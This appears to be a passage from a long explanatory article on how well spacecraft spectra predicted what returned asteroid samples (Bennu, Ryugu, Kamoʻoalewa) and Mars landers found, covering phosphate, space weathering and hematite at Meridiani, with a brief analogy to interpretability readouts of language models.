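When a sample disagrees with a remote reading, the analysts may have made a wrong identification, as they did with olivine in the Moon's young lavas, or missed a mineral that was there. Or the reading may be right about the visible surface while the sample comes from different material. Analysts need to know which happened, because a better spectral library might prevent a wrong identification but can't make a sample more representative.

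The same distinctions apply to readouts of language models. An NLA can confabulate a detail or omit something that the activation contains. It can also describe an activation correctly, but a researcher might check that description against an activation from a different layer or token, where the information has changed.

### The missing phosphate

Some of the dark stones in the sample, which the team calls mottled, have bright veins and crusts. Spacecraft spectra had suggested that bright veins in Bennu's boulders were carbonate, so Lauretta and colleagues were surprised to find phosphate in a mottled stone. Later work identified it as a magnesium-rich phosphate containing a lot of water. The sample plan mentions phosphates only in a general list of materials that may have formed Bennu's parent asteroid. Nothing in the meteorites most like Bennu had suggested this phosphate would be there,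 and neither spectrometer had detected it.

The spectrometers had also missed sulfides, but the comparison with meteorites had led scientists to expect them. Such a comparison can point to a mineral that the instruments can't detect only if the known examples contain it. Samples from the asteroid Ryugu do contain hydrated phosphate, which suggests that meteorites were an incomplete guide to this kind of asteroid.

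Hamilton and colleagues (2026) estimated from three-dimensional X-ray images that phosphate made up 0.5% to 1.5% of the volume of one mottled stone. The phosphate absorbs X-rays almost as weakly as air, so the two are hard to tell apart by brightness. To separate them, the team trained a neural network on five hand-marked slices. They also estimated by eye that bright material covered perhaps 2% to 3.5% of the visible area of such stones. Isolated phosphate grains made up far less than 1% of the aggregate, an unsorted portion of small particles.

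Those amounts are below the 5% level at which the team's blind test had given mixed or unreliable results. Laboratory thermal spectra of mottled fragments lacked phosphate's two main bands, near 9.3 and 10.8 micrometres, even though phosphate was visible on the outside. Since a spectrometer a few centimetres from the rock didn't detect those bands, it is not surprising that one in orbit didn't either.

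The phosphate may still have left a trace in the orbital data. Bennu's thermal spectrum has a small peak near 7 micrometres, which the team had attributed to fine carbonate or sulfide. All three stones that Hamilton and colleagues cut and polished contain sulfide, but none has the peak, so they ruled sulfide out. Carbonate remains a good candidate, but phosphate on the mottled fragments produces a peak in almost the same place. Researchers are re-examining the spacecraft data to see whether they could have detected the phosphate.

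The discovery also raised the possibility that the veins on Bennu's boulders were phosphate misidentified as carbonate. This phosphate contains so much water that it produces a broad band around 3 micrometres. Hamilton and colleagues compared 12 spacecraft spectra of the veins with Bennu's average spectrum and found that the band was no wider at the veins. Carbonate is also widespread in the sample, so the team probably missed the phosphate rather than mistaking it for carbonate.

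### A red sample from a blue asteroid

Spectroscopists call a surface red if its reflectance rises towards longer wavelengths and blue if it falls. Bennu belongs to the B types, a rare class of asteroids with blue spectra, and more than 99% of its surface is blue between 0.4 and 2.5 micrometres. The aggregate sample is red over the same range, and redder than any part of Bennu that the spacecraft observed.

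The hydroxyl band also differs. It is centred at 2.71 micrometres in the aggregate and 2.74 on the asteroid, and it is considerably narrower in the aggregate. A narrow band at 2.71 is typical of hydroxyl bonded to magnesium. The asteroid's broader band suggests that its visible surface also holds more water.

The shorter wavelength appears in more than one portion of the sample. In *Spectral variations between Bennu and Ryugu grains*, Nardelli, Brunetto and colleagues (2026) measured about 100 Bennu grains in Japan with a different instrument, in a nitrogen-filled chamber. The band's average position was 2.716 micrometres, and nearly 90% of the grains were within 0.003 micrometres of it.

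Hamilton and colleagues think the sample probably differs from the visible surface, and they consider several reasons why the top layer might be different. The sampling head sank about half a metre into loose material and collected from various depths, whereas the spectrometers detect only the top tens to hundreds of micrometres.

Before the capsule landed, the sample plan predicted that material unaffected by space weathering would be redder than Bennu's average surface and have a sharper hydroxyl band at a shorter wavelength. The plan also proposed that Hokioi, the crater where the spacecraft collected the sample, had formed recently. The sample matched on all these points, and the band positions fall in the expected order, from 2.74 micrometres for the older average surface to 2.72 in the crater and 2.71 in the sample. Laboratory weathering of two similar meteorites also broadened the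 band and shifted it to longer wavelengths. About 4% of the grains Nardelli and colleagues studied had bands at longer wavelengths, comparable to those of weathered grains from Ryugu.

The case for weathering isn't complete. According to the plan, fresh material would be darker than average in visible light, but the aggregate reflected about 5.5% of the light at 0.55 micrometres, compared with 4.4% for Bennu as a whole. More importantly, the width of the band around 3 micrometres is nearly the same everywhere on Bennu, even in the young crater, before and after the sampler disturbed it. If weathering had added the extra water, older surfaces should have a wider band.

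Phosphate could explain several of the differences together, because it is bright, blue and full of water. Rocks may tend to break along veins, which would leave phosphate exposed on the broken faces. Because the surrounding rock is so dark, even a small amount could affect the asteroid's spectrum disproportionately. Milliken, Hiroi and colleagues (2026), in *The role of composition in the spectral evolution of carbonaceous asteroids*, favour a large role for phosphate. They measured many kinds of particles and stones and found that phosphate strongly influenced both the slope and the average strength of the hydration band, but no single sample reproduced Bennu's average spectrum. The two papers share several authors, including Hamilton and Milliken, so they don't support the idea independently.

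Nobody has yet shown how phosphate would become concentrated at the surface, or calculated how much Bennu would need for this explanation to work. If the phosphate is in the bright veins, the explanation is also hard to reconcile with their spectra, which show no extra water.

Differences in particle size, surface texture, organic content and viewing conditions could also change the slope, and some of these are hard to separate from weathering. The ground in the crater became redder when the spacecraft touched down. The touchdown brought up fresher material but also reduced the average particle size, and either change could have reddened the surface. *Space weathering effects in Bennu asteroid samples* attributes the weathering changes in the crater largely to melted droplets and splashes from tiny impacts, but allows for some effect of composition or grain size.

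Hamilton and colleagues cannot choose between these causes because the available spectra don't isolate any one of them. The invented minerals A and B posed the same problem. The most useful new measurement would be a spectrum of grains from the very top of the surface. The sampling head carried 24 pads of stainless-steel Velcro to catch such grains, but researchers had extracted too few to measure spectra of their weathered surfaces. A quantitative model could also help, but it would have to reproduce the blue slope, the lower reflectance of young surfaces and the constant width of the hydration band together.

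How to classify the disagreement depends on its cause. If the cause is weathering, the reading of Bennu's minerals was right and the sample came from beneath the altered layer. If phosphate causes much of the blue slope, the team missed a mineral that affects the whole asteroid's spectrum, and other B-type asteroids may contain it too.

In either case, it would be a mistake to recalibrate OVIRS to match the sample, as a Japanese team did with the spectrometer that mapped Ryugu, because that would make Bennu, a blue asteroid, appear red in the data. The aggregate's spectrum is also a poor template for recognising similar asteroids through a telescope.

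The sample may represent variation across Bennu's surface better than variation with depth. Belhadfa, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Surface Heterogeneity Across Asteroid (101955) Bennu*, compared spacecraft spectra of the four candidate sampling sites. The sites differed measurably at a scale of 2 to 10 metres, whereas earlier maps with spots of 20 to 30 metres had looked nearly uniform. Nightingale, the site in Hokioi crater that the mission team chose, had the shallowest hydroxyl band on average (10.5% deep, compared with 11.3% at the site with the deepest band), but its individual spectra covered the range of all four sites.

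Belhadfa and colleagues take this as evidence that the sample is representative. Nightingale also had the most near-infrared spectra, nearly 12,000 compared with about 3,300 to 9,300 at the other sites, which by itself makes extreme values more likely. Comparing surface spectra also can't show whether the material half a metre down is the same.

### Solid rock as a reference

The sample also let the team test its inference about dust. Bennu's main silicate band, near 10 micrometres, is broader than in any of the meteorite spectra. The team suspected a layer of fine dust, perhaps 5 to 15 micrometres thick, because the band changes shape when light passes through several small grains. But a mixture of minerals not found in any meteorite in the collections could also have explained the broad band.

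Hamilton and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by measuring Bennu rock without the dust. They scanned polished sections of an angular stone and a hummocky (lumpy) one in spots no more than a few tenths of a millimetre across, and averaged the results. The spectra resembled those of solid CI meteorites and lacked the broadening. The minerals therefore did not cause the broadening, and the team concluded that thin or patchy dust almost certainly did.

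This goes against spectroscopists' general assumption that powders, with grains up to about 65 micrometres, are the best reference material for asteroid surfaces. Powders scatter light as dusty ground does. On an airless body such as the Moon, fine dust may also develop a steep temperature difference between its top and the layer just below, which changes the heat spectrum.

Neither reason applies well to Bennu. Its surface is mostly boulders and coarse fragments with little dust on top. It is also so dark that it absorbs sunlight very close to the surface, so the temperature difference doesn't form. Solid pieces measured in an ordinary laboratory are therefore useful references for the thermal infrared spectra of small, dark, fast-rotating asteroids. A spectral library that contains the right minerals can still give a poor match if all its specimens are powders.

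Powders are still needed to model the dust, and a polished section is only an approximate match for a boulder. Polishing makes the surface reflect more light, and the glue that holds the section together can add its own spectral bands, which Hamilton and colleagues largely subtracted.

Magnesium-bearing phyllosilicates should absorb between about 14 and 19 micrometres, but this band was very weak in the spectra of Bennu's surface. After the spacecraft collected its sample, the band appeared in the spectrum of dust stuck to the optics of OTES, which supported the phyllosilicate reading well before the capsule reached Earth. All three polished sections show the band clearly. The sample shows no spectral sign of later heating, one of the proposed reasons for the weak band. Particle size and heat from neighbouring rocks remain plausible explanations.

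The mottled stone was an exception to the good match with meteorites. Its silicate band was broader and had shifted to 10.8 micrometres. None of 73 meteorite spectra resembled its average spectrum, so an analyst who had found this spectrum on Bennu could not have matched it to anything in the meteorite library. Phosphate absorbs near that wavelength, but the shift occurred where the electron microscope showed dark patches, which were mostly carbon, probably in organic material. Differences in the proportions or structure of the phyllosilicates might also contribute.

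### Why two wavelength ranges did better than one

Hamilton and colleagues give much of the credit for the successful predictions to combining OVIRS and OTES, and judge that neither instrument alone would have characterised Bennu as completely. In 2020, the only definite evidence of organic compounds and carbonates lay between 3.2 and 3.6 micrometres, a range that only OVIRS covered. OTES provided the limit on anhydrous silicates and most of the evidence about dust. The dust evidence also helped in interpreting the OVIRS spectra, because particle size can strongly alter band depths and slopes in the near-infrared.

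Some minerals were identified from features in more than one wavelength range. Magnetite has a weak feature at 0.55 micrometres and stronger ones near 18 and 29, and faults in one instrument would be unlikely to produce all of them. The evidence for carbonate also became stronger after the sample arrived. A faint feature near 11.4 micrometres appears in almost all the OTES spectra, and laboratory spectra of the sample show it wherever carbonate is present. This suggests that small amounts of carbonate are spread widely over Bennu, not confined to the bright veins.

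The team didn't publish separate predictions from each instrument, so there is no direct measure of how much combining them improved the result. Breitenfeld (2021) provides a partial comparison. It used machine learning to predict mineral abundances from thermal spectra, with training mixtures measured in a vacuum to imitate an asteroid. The analysis supported the broad match with carbonaceous meteorites, so the thermal range alone was probably enough for the general classification. The second range mattered more for details, especially carbonates and organic matter.

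Adding wavelengths helps identify a mineral only if it has a recognisable band in at least one of them. Even with both instruments, the team had to infer from meteorites that Bennu contained sulfides, which made up about a tenth of the first dust it analysed.

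## How altered surfaces mislead: Ryugu and Kamoʻoalewa

The doubt about Bennu's colour comes from a problem that affects every airless body. A spectrometer detects light from only the top fraction of a millimetre, the layer most exposed to space. If that exposure has weathered the layer, an analyst can describe the surface correctly and still be wrong about the rock underneath. Weathering did not stop astronomers from identifying Itokawa, a small stony asteroid, but it probably misled them about Ryugu. They are still arguing about Kamoʻoalewa, where a Chinese spacecraft has just collected its first sample.

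### What exposure does to a spectrum

The solar wind is a stream of charged particles from the Sun, mostly hydrogen and helium nuclei. They penetrate some tens of nanometres into a grain and disorder its crystal structure. Micrometeoroids, specks of dust travelling at kilometres per second, melt or vaporise tiny spots, and some of the vapour condenses on neighbouring grains. On bodies made of dry silicates, such as the Moon, both processes turn some of the iron in the minerals into metal particles much smaller than a micrometre.

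The altered rim may be only a thousandth as thick as the grain, but light crosses it both entering and leaving every grain it passes through. *Tianwen-2 target asteroid (469219) Kamo'oalewa* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three effects on silicate surfaces. The surface gets darker, and it gets redder because the iron particles absorb short wavelengths more strongly than long ones. Its absorption bands also become shallower, because less of the light that reaches the detector has travelled through intact crystal.

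The centre of a silicate band moves much less, usually by no more than 10 nanometres (0.01 micrometres), because the remaining crystal still absorbs at the same wavelengths. Analysts therefore rely most on the band centre, and least on the slope, to work out what a weathered silicate surface is made of.

Itokawa is the best evidence that telescope spectra can reveal an asteroid's composition despite weathering. Ordinary chondrites, the most common meteorites, consist mainly of olivine, pyroxene and metal. One group, the LL chondrites, is low in iron and metal. The common S-type asteroids have similar bands but redder spectra, so either they were made of something else or weathering had reddened them. Astronomers had linked Itokawa to the LL chondrites from telescope spectra before Japan's first Hayabusa spacecraft set off. In 2010 the spacecraft brought back grains whose minerals and oxygen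 isotopes matched LL chondrites. The grains also carried tiny iron particles produced by weathering.

Itokawa is only moderately weathered, though. Astronomers class it as Sq, midway between the fresh-looking Q types and the redder S types, so its grains don't show how well the method works on a heavily weathered surface. They also provide little evidence about asteroids rich in water-bearing minerals, which weather differently.

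### Ryugu's shallow band

Hayabusa2 reached Ryugu in June 2018, and by mid-August its near-infrared spectrometer, NIRS3, had taken more than 69,000 spectra. In *The surface composition of asteroid 162173 Ryugu from Hayabusa2 near-infrared spectroscopy*, Kitazato, Milliken and colleagues (2019) found a hydroxyl band at 2.72 micrometres in every area they observed. Its position suggested hydroxyl bonded to magnesium, as in the clay-like minerals of water-altered meteorites. The band was missing from the instrument's spectra of the Moon, which made an instrumental fault unlikely.

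However, the band was only 7% to 10% deep, and the surface reflected just 1.7% of the light at 2 micrometres. No published meteorite spectrum matched perfectly. The closest were from a piece of the CI meteorite Ivuna heated to 500 °C and from MET 01072, a meteorite shocked by a collision. Heat drives hydroxyl out of clay-like minerals and darkens them, so both had weak bands and dark, flat spectra. Heating also fit what was known of Ryugu's history. Its low density suggested that it was a pile of rubble left over from a collision, which could have supplied the heat.

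The 2019 paper also listed other explanations. Water might have altered Ryugu's rock only slightly. The asteroid might once have passed closer to the Sun, which would have baked its surface. Dark carbon-rich material might be hiding part of the band. Space weathering might also have destroyed hydroxyl in the top layer, as laboratory experiments suggested it could. Kitazato and colleagues noted that space weathering might explain why the band was weak everywhere, but they still described the heated and shocked meteorites as the best available match.

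Space weathering, the explanation researchers now favour, was among the original candidates, but heating had the advantage that a matching specimen already existed. Meteorites lose their outer surface as they pass through Earth's atmosphere, so collections contain almost no naturally weathered surfaces from asteroids like Ryugu. An analyst who ranks explanations by how well a library spectrum fits will tend to underrate any process that the library's specimens have not been through.

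The returned grains were strong evidence against the heating explanation. Noguchi, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) report in *Space weathering observed on the samples returned from Ryugu* that every investigation up to then had found the grains to be like CI meteorites, rich in saponite and serpentine, two clay-like minerals. Severe heating would have decomposed these minerals. The hydroxyl band was also about twice as deep in the samples as in the orbital spectra, according to Onuma and colleagues.

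Noguchi and colleagues found two kinds of damage on the surfaces of weathered grains. In some areas the clay-like minerals had lost their crystal structure, and in others they had partly melted. In both, iron had changed to a less oxidised form and the minerals had lost hydroxyl. To find the causes, the team compared the damage with the results of two experiments. Bombarding unweathered grains with helium reproduced the loss of crystal structure, so the solar wind probably caused it. Firing laser pulses at the Murchison meteorite to imitate the heat of tiny impacts produced similar melting.

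In April 2019, Hayabusa2 fired a projectile into Ryugu and exposed material from below the surface. The excavated material had a slightly stronger hydroxyl band than its surroundings, and the band's centre was shifted. This would be expected if the band were weakened mainly near the surface, but the difference was small, and the crater alone could not have confirmed that explanation.

The band centre for Ryugu's surface as a whole is about 6 nanometres longer in wavelength than that of fresh material. On A0283, a weathered grain from the returned sample, the shift is up to 8 nanometres. Bennu's band is shifted in the same direction, by several times as much. NIRS3 takes a reading only about every 18 nanometres, so a 6-nanometre shift is a third of the gap between neighbouring readings. Analysts can detect it only by fitting a curve through several readings and averaging many spectra. In 2019,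 Kitazato and colleagues could say only that the band position did not vary across Ryugu by more than 18 nanometres.

### How much of the difference is weathering

Particle size, like weathering, can change a band's depth. For material like the CM meteorites, Kitazato and colleagues cite experiments in which larger particles gave deeper bands, lower reflectance and redder slopes. If Ryugu's surface is coarser than the sample, particle size should have made the orbital band deeper, the opposite of what was observed. A surface with a lot of very fine material could have a shallower band. Porosity, the share of empty space between and inside grains, lowers the overall reflectance. This may help explain why Ryugu is so dark, but it would not alone make the band shallower relative to the light on either side.

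The data processing may also be a cause. Ryugu's surface was warm enough (about 60 to 100 °C in daytime) to emit infrared light in the range that NIRS3 measured, so the team had to estimate this light and subtract it. The measured band was deeper where the estimated temperature was higher, which suggested to the team that the subtraction or the calibration might be producing some of the variation. If the band strengths match as well as Kitazato's later recalibration found, little difference in depth is left to explain.

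The shift in the band's position is more specific evidence for weathering, because damage to the mineral changes the bond that absorbs the light. Particle size and porosity change how far light travels through the minerals, and a poor temperature correction can distort the sides of a band, but none of these changes the bond. The microscope images also show the damage directly. The shift and the images together make a strong case that weathering altered Ryugu's surface and weakened the band, but they don't establish that it accounts for the whole difference in depth. Noguchi and colleagues write only that weathering "likely contributed".

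The first reading of Ryugu was therefore right about the minerals but probably wrong about their history. The same error is possible for other dark, carbon-rich asteroids, which astronomers know only through telescopes, because a weak hydroxyl band can mean that an asteroid lost water throughout or only from its outermost layer. Some asteroids probably were heated, so it would also be a mistake to assume that a weak band always comes from the surface alone.

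### Three readings of one spectrum

Kamoʻoalewa is the same kind of test, but nobody knows the answer yet. Astronomers discovered it in 2016. It orbits the Sun but stays between about 14 and 40 million kilometres from Earth (Cameron, 2026, *Chinese spacecraft beams back first image of Earth's "mini moon"*). It spins once every 28 minutes and is very faint. Until 2026, almost every argument about its composition relied on one spectrum, which Sharkey, Reddy and colleagues (2021) published in *Lunar-like silicate material forms the Earth quasisatellite (469219) 2016 HO3 Kamoʻoalewa*.

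That spectrum had a band near 1 micrometre, which indicates olivine or pyroxene, and an extremely red slope. Sharkey and colleagues found that it differed strongly from the spectra of reddened stony asteroids and resembled lunar soil from the Apollo 14 site. Jiao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Asteroid Kamoʻoalewa's journey from the lunar Giordano Bruno crater to Earth 1:1 resonance*, found that the common asteroid types didn't match it. Asteroids related to Vesta have strong bands but are not red enough, and the rare olivine-rich A types have much flatter spectra beyond 1.5 micrometres. The best matches were soils from Apollo 14 and the Soviet Luna 24 mission.

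The orbit seemed to support this. Rock thrown up by an impact can escape the Moon if it leaves faster than 2.38 kilometres per second. Most of this debris scatters away from Earth and the Moon, but simulations showed that a little could end up in an orbit like Kamoʻoalewa's. Jiao and colleagues identified Giordano Bruno, a young crater, as a likely source.

Showing that the Moon could have supplied the asteroid is not the same as showing that it probably did. Zhang and colleagues cite simulations by Marco Fenucci's team in which the main asteroid belt supplies more than ten times as many objects of this kind as Giordano Bruno does. By Bayes' rule,

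odds after seeing the spectrum = odds before × (probability of the spectrum if lunar / probability of the spectrum if asteroidal).

If the prior odds are 10 to 1 against Kamoʻoalewa coming from the Giordano Bruno crater, the crater becomes the more likely source only if the spectrum is more than ten times as probable for lunar debris as for a belt asteroid. A ratio that high might have seemed reasonable when no other known silicate-rich asteroid was as red as Kamoʻoalewa, but Zhang and colleagues searched larger surveys and found three that are redder.

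They also proposed a different composition, LL chondrite like Itokawa's but much more weathered. They first reanalysed the 2021 spectrum to find the centre of its absorption band. Because the data were noisy, they generated 10,000 versions of the spectrum with random errors matched to the noise. In each version, they drew a straight continuum between 0.664 and 1.230 micrometres and fitted a curve to the band. This gave a centre of 1.001 ± 0.028 micrometres and a depth of 15.7% ± 2.1%. This range of centres largely overlaps that of LL chondrites and partly overlaps those of L chondrites and one other type of meteorite.

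They kept only the 4,637 versions whose fitted curve had a dip. In the other half, noise had erased the band. The quoted uncertainty therefore applies only if the band is real and has roughly the assumed shape. Discarding the versions without a dip also tends to make the average depth too large.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether weathering could make an LL chondrite as red as Kamoʻoalewa. They fired laser pulses at a solid slab and a fine powder of the LL chondrite Kheneg Ljouâd. The slab stopped reddening while it was still far less red than Kamoʻoalewa. The powder became red enough after a dose that they equate to 9.3 million years of exposure at Earth's distance from the Sun. The same conversion gives 2.9 million years for Itokawa, close to the 3 million that other researchers had obtained from gas trapped in its grains. Powders of L and H chondrites, the other two ordinary groups,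 did not become red enough. The table gives the results for the LL powder.

| | Fresh LL powder | After the laser | Kamoʻoalewa, 2021 spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectance at 0.55 micrometres | 30.3% | 8.5% | Not measured |
| Band depth | 30.8% | 14.9% | 15.7% ± 2.1% |
| Band centre (micrometres) | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.001 ± 0.028 |

The experiment gives a value for the weathering factor w from the invented example of minerals A and B. The band kept 14.9/30.8 of its depth, so w was about 0.48. The band's centre moved by 15 nanometres, which is more than the usual limit of 10 but within the uncertainty of the asteroid measurement.

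None of the three lunar materials that earlier researchers had proposed matched both the centre and the depth as well as the powder did. But Zhang and colleagues accept that they did not search all lunar materials, and they don't rule out the Moon. Their orbital evidence doesn't count against it either, because neither of their two models includes the Moon as a possible source. One model gives a 72% chance that the asteroid came from a region at the inner edge of the belt and a 20% chance that it came from the Hungaria region. The other gives an 82% chance that it came from the Flora family, a group of fragments from one ancient collision. This second model took an LL composition as an input, so it can't confirm that composition.

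Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composition and Space Weathering Characteristics of Tianwen-2 Mission's First Target Near-Earth Asteroid*, analysed the same spectrum and concluded that the surface is only lightly weathered. They too found a band centre of 1.00 micrometre, but they argue that the true centre is probably at a longer wavelength, because the good data stop at 1.25 micrometres and cut off part of the band. A longer wavelength would mean more olivine than in typical S-type asteroids. Olivine reddens about five times as much as one common type of pyroxene under the same exposure, so a little weathering could make an olivine-rich surface very red and leave the band fairly deep.

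The exposure estimate uses lunar soils to relate two brightness ratios to a standard measure of soil maturity. Kamoʻoalewa scored 26 ± 20, which is immature to moderately mature on the lunar scale. A second method gave 44 and 46, only just within the first result's error range. The estimate also assumes that the asteroid weathers like lunar soil.

Heavy weathering of one rock can thus produce much the same spectrum as light weathering of another, and weathered lunar rock is a third possibility. This is the identifiability problem again, and the noise makes it worse. All three readings also depended on the same data, so reanalysis could not reveal an error in the measurements themselves. The spectrum that Liu and colleagues used had only two points beyond 1.25 micrometres.

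### A new spectrum and a first picture

The James Webb Space Telescope observed Kamoʻoalewa in February 2026 at wavelengths from 0.7 to 5.1 micrometres, without interference from Earth's atmosphere. *JWST Characterization of Earth Quasi-Satellite (469219) Kamoʻoalewa* (Sharkey, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new spectrum is much less red between 1 and 2.5 micrometres than the one Sharkey's team published in 2021, and looks more like the spectrum of an ordinary stony asteroid than that of weathered lunar soil. The asteroid may not have the extreme redness that all three readings were meant to explain.

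The band differs too. JWST measured its centre at 0.93 ± 0.01 micrometres and its depth at 3.0% ± 0.5%, and found no band near 2 micrometres. The centre differs from Zhang and colleagues' value by about 2.4 times the combined uncertainty, and the depth is about a fifth of theirs. The comparison is rough because the two teams drew the continuum differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in depth.

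Sharkey and colleagues do not know why the colours disagree. In April 2026 they repeated part of the 2021 observation with the same ground-based telescope. The new colour agreed with JWST's, but bad weather limited its precision, and it was also consistent with the corresponding 2021 measurement. Among other possible causes, they suspect the way the 2021 analysis removed the background light. The asteroid's brightness varied less as it rotated than it had in 2021, which suggests the two sets of observations viewed it from different angles. If its surface is patchy, that might explain some of the disagreement.

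JWST also recorded a little of the asteroid's heat, from which the team estimated a diameter of 18 ± 2 metres. An asteroid that small must reflect a lot of sunlight to be as bright as this one. The team put its albedo, roughly the fraction of sunlight it reflects, at 0.59, and at no less than about 0.36 in the models that fit. These figures depend on separating the faint heat from reflected sunlight. To do that, the team had to extend a straight line from shorter wavelengths, which they call "a major assumption".

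China's Tianwen-2 spacecraft provided a separate check on the size in July 2026, when it took a picture from about 20 kilometres away. Zhang Pengfei, who led the LL chondrite study, told Peng (2026), in *China's asteroid hunter nears target after 400 days*, that the asteroid seemed to be only 20 to 30 metres across, whereas the team had estimated about 57. That estimate came from a companion paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Shape, regolith size and thickness, SMFe0 content, and spectral type* (2026), which uses the standard relation

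D = (1329 / √p) × 10^(−H/5),

where D is the diameter in kilometres, p the albedo and H a measure of the asteroid's brightness at a standard distance (a larger H means a fainter object). The team took p = 0.1 because their laser-darkened powder reflected about that much. With H = 24.33, this gives 0.057 kilometres.

We can instead use the photographed size to solve the relation for the albedo. A diameter of 30 metres gives p = 0.36, and 20 metres gives 0.82. H is uncertain because the asteroid's brightness changes so much as it spins. If the asteroid were one magnitude fainter than assumed, the albedo would be divided by 2.5, but a diameter of 30 metres would still give about 0.15.

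The team predicted the size by assuming a dark surface, so the wrong size is evidence against that surface. It is equally strong evidence against the weathered lunar soil that Sharkey's team favoured in 2021, which has an albedo of about 0.1 or less. LL chondrite could still be the explanation if the surface were fresher and brighter, but typical S-type asteroids have bands 10% to 30% deep near both 1 and 2 micrometres, and JWST detected nothing like them.

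Sharkey and colleagues now suggest a fourth composition, that of the E-type asteroids. These are bright and probably consist of the same material as aubrites, meteorites made mostly of enstatite, a pyroxene with hardly any iron. Because it has so little iron, enstatite has at most a weak absorption band near 0.9 micrometres and none near 2. The match isn't exact, because Kamoʻoalewa's band is centred at 0.93 micrometres and those of aubrites are usually centred between 0.89 and 0.91. Oldhamite, a calcium sulfide found in aubrites, absorbs weakly near 0.96 micrometres and could shift the combined band to a longer wavelength.

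This explanation needs a second mineral to make the first fit, and the evidence for it is a single band 3% deep, so it is plausible but unconfirmed. It fits the orbital evidence about as well as some of the other explanations. Zhang and colleagues' first model gave a 20% chance that the object came from the Hungaria region, which contains a family of mostly E-type asteroids. They had set that type aside because it lacks a band at 1.001 micrometres, but that objection is much weaker if the object's band is at 0.93.

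### What the sample could settle

On 5 December 2026, Tianwen-2 collected its first sample. The spacecraft matched the asteroid's rotation from a height of 30 metres, descended vertically and touched the surface at 11:59 a.m. Beijing time, according to the China National Space Administration's account in *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (People's Daily, 2026). It gathered the material with brushes and fast jets of gas, and video from an onboard camera confirmed that the sampling had worked.

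Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *天问二号探测器首次成功开展小行星采样* that the mission team plans more sampling before the spacecraft leaves in April 2027. Tianwen-2 has also been taking spectra and heat measurements since July, though the report gives no mineral composition. The capsule is due to land in the Gobi Desert in November 2027, according to Astronomy's *Tianwen-2 arrives at target asteroid Kamoʻoalewa*. In the same article, the astronomer Mikael Granvik, a co-author of the LL chondrite study, concludes from the first image that the object seems "of asteroidal origin". The landing is almost a year away, so there is time to work out which findings would support which hypothesis.

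| Hypothesis | Findings in the sample that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Rock from the Moon | Mostly plagioclase, pyroxene and olivine with lunar chemistry, and oxygen isotopes like those of the Earth and Moon |
| Strongly weathered LL chondrite | Iron-bearing olivine and pyroxene with the oxygen isotopes of LL chondrites, damaged rims on many grains, and about 0.29% by weight of tiny iron particles |
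| Olivine-rich and lightly weathered | More olivine than in ordinary S-type material, with few damaged rims |
| Enstatite-rich, like aubrites | Mostly enstatite with almost no iron, together with oldhamite |

Oxygen isotopes are the usual test of where a rock came from, and they would clearly distinguish lunar rock from LL chondrites. They are much less useful for distinguishing lunar rock from aubrites, whose oxygen isotope ratios are almost the same as those of the Earth and Moon. That distinction would have to be based on minerals. Iron-free enstatite with oldhamite would be hard to explain in a lunar rock, as would abundant plagioclase in an aubrite. Oldhamite breaks down in moist air, so the sample must be kept dry for this test.

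The sample could confirm the rock's proposed composition without confirming its proposed degree of weathering. If the grains turned out to be LL chondrite but few had damaged rims, Zhang and colleagues would be right about the composition but wrong about the weathering. They predict 0.29% tiny iron particles, not far above the roughly 0.2% they cite for Itokawa, so laboratories would have to measure the amount precisely to tell strong weathering from moderate.

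The bulk of the sample is better evidence of Kamoʻoalewa's origin than a few odd grains, which may have come from another body. Bennu carries boulders that probably came from Vesta, and Kamoʻoalewa, which stays near the Earth and Moon, could have picked up some lunar dust. Grains from the very top of the surface are the most useful for studying weathering, but brushes and gas jets may mix them with fresher material from below. Tianwen-2's spectra of the sampling site, taken before and after touchdown, could help show how much the surface differs from what lies beneath it.

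## Checking orbital maps at landing sites

Researchers can check a mineral map of a whole planet only at the few places where they have samples or rover measurements. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) lists nine American spacecraft and one Chinese one that have landed successfully on Mars. Researchers compare the orbital reading of a landing site with what the lander found, and if the two agree, they interpret the same orbital signal in the same way elsewhere. Some kinds of orbital reading have matched the lander findings well and others badly. This extrapolation also assumes that the rest of the planet resembles the landing sites.

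### Hematite at Meridiani

The Thermal Emission Spectrometer (TES) on the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter detected hematite, an iron oxide, on a plain called Meridiani Planum. Christensen, Bandfield and colleagues (2000), in *Detection of crystalline hematite mineralization on Mars by the Thermal Emission Spectrometer*, subtracted the average spectrum of the surrounding region to show how the plain differed. The shape of the remaining bands indicated grains larger than about 5 to 10 micrometres, much coarser than the hematite pigment in rusty dust.

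The amount of hematite was harder to determine, because grain size also affects band depth. Grains 10 micrometres across would have to cover 40% to 60% of the surface to produce the observed bands, but grains larger than 30 micrometres only about 10%. The hematite's origin was also uncertain. *Effect of precursor mineralogy on the thermal infrared emission spectra of hematite* notes that researchers had proposed ways for the deposits to form both with and without water.

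The rover Opportunity landed there in January 2004, and its infrared spectrometer, Mini-TES, soon found hematite (Spaceflight Now, *Opportunity finds what it went to Mars looking for*). Mini-TES worked much like the instrument in orbit, so the two could have shared an error. The rover's Mössbauer spectrometer provided better confirmation because its method has little in common with infrared spectroscopy. It exposes a sample to gamma rays and records which energies the sample's iron nuclei absorb, which depend on the mineral that contains the iron. *Jarosite and hematite at Meridiani Planum from Opportunity's Mossbauer spectrometer* (Klingelhoefer, Morris and colleagues, 2004) reported hematite in both the soil and the outcrop.

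Much of the hematite was in small, hard spherules, which probably grew inside the rock when it was wet. Wind had worn away the softer rock and left the spherules on the plain. They are a few millimetres across, which favours the lower of the orbital estimates. The orbital map was right about the mineral, but it showed a surface accumulation, not the composition of the bedrock.

The bedrock was more informative about water. *In Situ Evidence for an Ancient Aqueous Environment at Meridiani Planum, Mars* (Squyres, Grotzinger and colleagues, 2004) reports that sulfates make up several tens of percent of the rock by weight. They include jarosite, an iron sulfate that contains hydroxyl. Some of the layering also indicated that flowing water had moved the sediment. The hematite detected from orbit had led NASA to the right place, but much of the evidence for water came from minerals and textures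 that scientists discovered only on the ground.

### Gusev's missing lakebed

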